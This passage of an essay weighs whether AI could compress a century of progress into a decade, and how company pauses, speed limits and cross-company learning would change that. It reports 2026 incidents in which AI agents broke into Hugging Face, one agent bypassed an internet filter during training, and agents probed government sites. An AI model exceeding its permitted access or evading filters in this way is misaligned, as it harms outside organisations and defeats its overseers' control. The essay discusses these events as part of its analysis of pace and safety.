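They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that time. In their conservative scenario, human-level AI arrives after training runs have stopped growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the number of chips running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That is still a thousand times more than needed after they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for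 slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down.

Their argument therefore survives even if ε is zero or negative. Its weak point is the step from research effort to technology. They respond to worries about experiments by arguing that progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could provide most of it while medicine and particle physics lag. Abundant AI labour would also design better experiments and get more out of old data. However, a century of progress in mathematics and software would differ from the century they describe. Many of the inventions that caused its crises, including bombs, jets and satellites, needed factories and test sites. A decade with progress concentrated in computing could still be disruptive, but the missile crisis is a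 poor guide to it.

Genewein and colleagues mention the opposing view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI may be a "normal technology", with effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology, and factories took decades to benefit from electric motors. On this view, software could improve a thousandfold in a year without the rest of the world changing nearly as fast.

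The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will probably delay most of the economic effects. It slows the AI research loop much less, because the companies that build the models adopt them for their own work within weeks. It also does little to prevent harm from systems that nobody outside the company has adopted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. If courts and regulators are slow to change, they are also slow to respond, which is the mismatch that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

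### Pauses as a cutoff

People can also stop the loop on purpose, and in 2026 companies began to do so. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

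In September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models with tools, along with testing and using them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) added that OpenAI will resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards.

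Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more than temporary halts. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists the three steps in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

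A single pause in hyperbolic growth delays the critical time by the length of the pause and leaves ε and the ceiling unchanged. A two-week pause postpones a singularity nine years away by 0.4 percent of the remaining time. The delay may be shorter than the pause, because chips keep accumulating in the meantime. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, a company that pauses for six months has almost twice as much compute when it resumes.

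Repeated pauses can remove the singularity. Suppose a rule requires a six-month pause at every tenfold gain in capability. The generation time then cannot shrink to zero, and infinitely many tenfold gains would take infinitely long. There is therefore no critical time, and A can rise at most 100-fold a year in the long run.

Ord also mentions speed limits, which would cap the gain in capability per month. If software that initially improves threefold a year is capped at tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain with ε = 1 takes 3.2 years instead of 11 months. With ε = 0.1 the cap makes no difference, because growth has only reached ninefold a year by the time the gain is thousandfold. A speed limit would therefore slow extreme growth far more than mild growth, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

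If only one company pauses, the result depends on how much the companies learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, each company has its own ratio R, and improvements pass between them. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 and each gains 0.3 from the other. Together they have an R of 1.1, so progress accelerates. If one stops, the other falls back to 0.8 and its progress no longer accelerates. But if the remaining company has an R of 1.2 by itself, the pause doesn't stop the acceleration.

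Like falling fertility, the pauses are human choices that the growth equation leaves out, and they can take effect long before t_c. A forecaster who looks only at chips, data and power would miss them, as von Foerster missed parents' choices.

The comparison fails because the incentives differ. Parents who had fewer children usually did so for their own benefit, and lost nothing if their neighbours had more. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A lasting pause therefore probably needs an agreement, which the fall in fertility did not, and the politics are unfavourable. The Associated Press's *Trump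 vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reported that the American president had rejected a slowdown.

A pause is also far easier to undo than the fall in fertility, which has lasted for generations. A paused company still has its models, its chips and its reasons to use them, so it can restart the loop within a day. But a handful of companies and governments can stop the loop just as quickly, while the fall in fertility took decades and the decisions of billions of people.

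A closer equivalent of falling fertility would be companies choosing to use the gains from better AI for something other than AI research. As customers paid more for AI services, a company might use more of its chips to serve them and leave a smaller share for experiments. This could happen without any company giving up an advantage, and it would weaken the loop for as long as customers paid well. So far, OpenAI's shift of research compute towards AI coding systems is evidence of the opposite.
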